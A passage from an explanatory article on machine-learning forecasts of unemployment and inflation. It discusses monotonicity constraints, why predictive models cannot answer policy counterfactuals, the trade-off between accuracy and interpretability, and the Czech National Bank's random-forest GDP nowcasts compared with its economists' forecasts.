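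The Bank of England's recent work adds a second restriction, called a monotonicity constraint. It fixes the direction of a predictor's effect while leaving its size and shape free. For example, a forecaster could require that faster production growth never raises the unemployment forecast. A network can meet this requirement by reversing the sign of production growth and allowing only positive weights. With ReLU units, however, such a network can represent only curves that get steeper, so researchers have developed more flexible designs. Adding a penalty to the training loss is simpler but doesn't guarantee the right direction everywhere.

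In 2025, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger applied both restrictions to a model of UK inflation, using boosted trees rather than a network. The model has one block for the inflation trend and four for domestic and global supply and demand. Unemployment is a predictor rather than the target, and appears in two blocks. In the demand block, unemployment above its normal level can only lower inflation, and in the supply block it can only raise it. The constrained model forecast about as accurately as a random forest and ordinary boosted trees. Without the constraints, it missed plausible cycles in demand.

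Constraints can improve forecasts from short series by ruling out accidental patterns, but they can also rule out real ones. For example, requiring past rises in unemployment to always increase the forecast would remove the hump that Buckmann and Joseph found. This would make forecasts worse if the hump is real, but might improve them if it comes from the peculiarities of a few recessions.

The direction in which an indicator should move the forecast can depend on the time span over which it is measured. In 2023, Chalaux and Turner used sign restrictions to select linear models that predict downturns in 20 OECD countries. They treated both strong growth in house prices over five years and a sharp fall in house prices in the latest quarter as possible warnings of a downturn.

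None of these studies tests a block network on unemployment. Buckmann and Potjagailo say it is an open question whether additive models forecast economic series as well as unrestricted ones. In other fields, additive models often perform worse than unrestricted ones, but those fields usually have much more data.

### What would happen under another policy?

A policymaker may ask what unemployment would be if the central bank cut interest rates by one percentage point. Entering lower rates into a regression or neural network forecasting model doesn't answer this, even if the network has readable blocks.

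Central banks usually cut rates when they expect unemployment to rise. In past data, rate cuts therefore often come before rising unemployment, even if the cuts made the rise smaller. A model trained on this data can correctly treat a cut as a sign that unemployment will rise, yet give a completely wrong estimate of the cut's effect.

Buckmann and Joseph report that, in both gradient boosting and ridge regression, the Treasury bill rate is negatively linked to the change in unemployment over the following year. If the link were causal, raising interest rates would lower unemployment. More plausibly, rates rise when the economy is strong. The link can still help a forecast, as it did for gradient boosting, where it was statistically significant.

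In 1976, Robert Lucas raised a further objection, known as the Lucas critique. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy can alter the relationships found in past data. Under Britain's 2020 furlough scheme, for example, firms cut far fewer jobs for a given fall in output than in earlier recessions, so a model fitted to older data would have forecast too much unemployment. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, defends prediction as a worthwhile aim in its own right but accepts that the critique applies to machine learning.

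Answering a policy question requires causal assumptions that the data alone can't supply. One approach is to find changes in interest rates that were not a response to the economy, such as decisions that surprised financial markets, and measure what followed. Another is to restrict a vector autoregression so that, for example, an unexpected rate rise must lower inflation for a few months. A structural model goes further and specifies how households and firms make decisions. Any of these methods can give wrong answers if its assumptions are wrong, but a policymaker can see and challenge those assumptions.

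Buckmann and Potjagailo stress that monotonicity constraints shape the relationship between a predictor and the forecast but do not identify the underlying shocks. Montes-Galdón similarly notes that groups of indicators do not identify these shocks, since employment reflects both the supply of workers and the demand for them.

A forecaster can still use a regression or a neural network for the central forecast and a causal model for the effect of a policy change. If the central forecast is 5.0% unemployment under current policy and the causal model estimates that the change would lower unemployment by 0.2 percentage points, the forecast with the change is 4.8%. This calculation is valid only if both models start from the same assumptions about current policy.

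### Is the extra accuracy worth it?

In Buckmann and Joseph's test, replacing ridge regression with a neural network lowered the average error by 0.05 percentage points, or about 85,000 people in a US labour force of 170 million. The network's average error was only 0.02 points lower than that of the AR1, which a forecaster can explain in one sentence. A forecaster who chooses the neural network for its accuracy has to calculate Shapley values, average them over many networks and explain to policymakers what they mean.

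Using predictors that people recognise, instead of factors, can reduce accuracy more than using a linear model instead of a network. Both methods were more accurate with factors, and the network's advantage almost disappeared, but the forecasts were harder to explain. Forecasters who need named series therefore have a slightly better reason to use a network, because its accuracy falls less than the linear model's.

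Buckmann and Joseph leave open whether accuracy and ease of explanation conflict, and Rudin calls it a myth that they must conflict for data in tables. In the tests on unemployment, the most accurate models were not the easiest to explain, but their gains in accuracy were small enough that a policymaker could reasonably choose a simpler model.

A forecaster can also use a network, or another nonlinear model, to improve a regression. If the charts show that falls in share prices matter more than rises, the regression can include separate coefficients for falls and rises:

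forecast = b + β₁ × (fall in share prices) + β₂ × (rise in share prices) + …

The new regression keeps part of the nonlinearity and remains easy to read. However, the charts come from models that were trained on the whole history, so testing the regression on the same years would overstate its accuracy.

### What central banks do

Buckmann and Potjagailo report that traditional linear methods, such as vector autoregressions and factor models, remain central at policy institutions because they are fairly easy to interpret and forecast well. According to Pereira, some central banks are experimenting with machine-learning estimates of current conditions to support or adjust their structural models.

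Much of the published work on explaining such models is research by central bank staff, not official forecasting. The Bank of England and European Central Bank papers all state that they don't represent their institution's views. At the Czech National Bank, Blaha (2026) forecast inflation with a random forest that predicts the whole range of outcomes, and used Shapley values to explain the results.

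Buckmann and Joseph also suggest that analysts compare the shapes that different models have learned and check how much they depend on the random seed. Managers can use the tables of errors. For decision makers, they recommend a chart of past forecasts and errors, along with the predictor shares of the best model only. They would include a predictor's curve only if it is similar across models.

Since 2023 the Czech National Bank has used a random forest in practice, alongside its economists, to estimate current-quarter GDP growth, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), which reports a speech by the bank's governor. The forest combines 1,000 simple models and uses early indicators such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. The economists have the same data on the same day, but can use all the bank's models and their own judgement.

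The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the random forest's was 0.22. The comparison covers no more than about 15 quarters, so this is effectively a tie. The governor expects the machine to be better soon, but says that for now a person still makes the judgment.
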